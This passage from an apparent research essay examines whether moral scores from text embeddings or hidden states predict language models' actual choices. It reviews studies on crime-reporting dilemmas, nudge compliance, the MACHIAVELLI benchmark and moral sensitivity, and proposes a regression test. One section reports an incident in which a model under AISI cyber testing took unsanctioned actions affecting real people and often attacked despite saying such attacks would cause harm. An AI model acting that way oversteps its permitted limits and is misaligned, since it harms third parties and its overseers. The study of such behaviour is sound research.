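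*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares prompted judgments with stated choices more directly. In its scenarios, someone witnesses a crime, which ranges from minor, such as a shove in a hallway, to critical, such as a beating that breaks bones. The offender may be a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered one of three questions about each scenario: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" or "Do you report it?" Each model answered all 1,296 prompts three times.

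All six models had a median rate above 90 per cent for calling it right to report. They predicted that people would report much less often, and these predictions varied more with the relationship. For example, o3-mini called it right to report a best friend's burglary but predicted that people wouldn't. The models' answers about what they themselves would do were closer to their judgments of what is right.

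The paper treats the gap between a model's judgments of what is right and its predictions of what people will do as an inconsistency that could lead to bad advice. That seems too harsh, since a person who thinks friends should report a burglary can consistently expect them not to. The agreement between a model's judgments and its own choices is more relevant here, but the two can often match by chance if the model usually answers yes to both questions. If it answered yes to each 90 per cent of the time, with no connection between the answers, they would still match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of cases. To show that the judgments predict the choices, researchers would need to compare the two answers scenario by scenario and find more agreement than chance would produce.

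Severity does little to separate a moral score from a pleasantness score, because worse crimes also have more unpleasant descriptions. The relationship to the offender is more useful, because reporting was less common when the offender was a relative rather than a stranger, although "their parent" makes the sentence no more unpleasant. A score for the crime alone would miss this effect. A researcher would have to score both reporting a parent and staying silent, and embeddings often handle phrases like "do not report" badly.

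Choices can also be too unstable to predict. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested how nine models respond to nudges towards a particular answer. On moral questions, they followed 36.8 per cent of nudges towards the benchmark's answer and 37.1 per cent of nudges away from it. On factual questions, the rates were 40.2 and 31.8 per cent, so the models were somewhat more likely to follow good advice than bad. More capable models were more selective about factual nudges but not about moral ones.

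A score computed only from the two options stays the same when someone adds a nudge. If it predicted a model's first answers perfectly and 37 per cent of those answers then changed under the nudge, it would predict only 63 per cent of the final answers. Unreliable choices limit how strongly a score can correlate with them, just as unreliable ratings do, so researchers should repeat each choice under several wordings before they attribute a weak correlation to the score.

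### Acting in a task

An immoral act can help a model achieve its goal in a task, whereas an immoral answer to a questionnaire gains it nothing. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and colleagues, 2023) creates this conflict with 134 text adventure games containing more than half a million scenes, which language models labelled for harms such as deception. The researchers found some tension between earning rewards and behaving ethically, but they could steer agents towards less harmful behaviour.

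A test of a moral score on such games would have to account for the reward. An agent that steals a key to win may still represent theft as wrong. If the analysis left out the reward, the theft would look like a failure of the score.

A model that recognises what matters morally in a text may not act on it. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distracting material, and compared the lists using an embedding model. Cosine similarity between a model's lists for the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for unrelated cases.

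The researchers conclude that the models identified the same moral content despite the distractions. The comparison is lenient, because two lists about the same case can have similar embeddings just by sharing a topic. Kilov and colleagues also state that we can't infer moral competence in practice from success at analysing written cases.

An incident from July 2026 shows how far a model's answers and actions can diverge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that these actions caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then studied the model in simulated versions of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos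 5's behaviour*, 2026). It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a model's answer to a question predicts what it will do, but less clear evidence that the model acted against its own moral judgment. The question was about harm to real people, not wrongness, and during the task the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A moral score for a description of the attack would have the same problem, because it would not depend on whether the model believed the targets were real when it acted.

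### The missing comparison

No known study correlates a moral score from text embeddings or hidden states with an unaltered model's choices and compares that score with pleasantness and prompted ratings. The closest are steering experiments, such as those in *Echoes of Deeds*, which add a direction to a model's hidden states. They show that a change along that direction can alter a response, but not that differences occurring without steering predict what the model will do.

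Most steering results also concern verdicts. Liga and colleagues tested a direction that separates moral phrases from phrases about other norms. Adding it made all 14 models more likely to call a matter moral, by 6 to 39 percentage points. When the prompt asked for a verdict without the word "morally", adding the direction made verdicts more negative for every kind of phrase, including descriptions of things, and the shift was not consistently larger for moral phrases. Because the effect wasn't specific to morality and the experiment included no choices, the harsher verdicts on moral phrases aren't evidence that the models would make more ethical choices.

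The missing comparison would not be difficult to run on an open model. For each pair of options A and B, a researcher could take the difference in moral score (ΔS), in human pleasantness ratings (ΔV) and in the model's own prompted ratings (ΔR), and fit

log[P(A) / P(B)] = β₀ + β₁ΔS + β₂ΔV + β₃ΔR

to the model's choices. P(A) is the probability of choosing A, and β₀ absorbs a general preference for the option in first place. Fitting the equation without ΔR would show whether the score adds anything to pleasantness, and the full equation would show whether it adds anything to asking. The researcher would then test the forecasts on dilemmas with new topics and wording.

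Some of the pairs could come from the scenes in which a market trader returns or keeps an overpayment. The model could run the stall in a simulation, with some customers who simply overpay and others who turn out to owe the trader the same amount. If a score from the model's hidden states predicted whether it returned the money in both cases, pleasantness could not easily explain the result.
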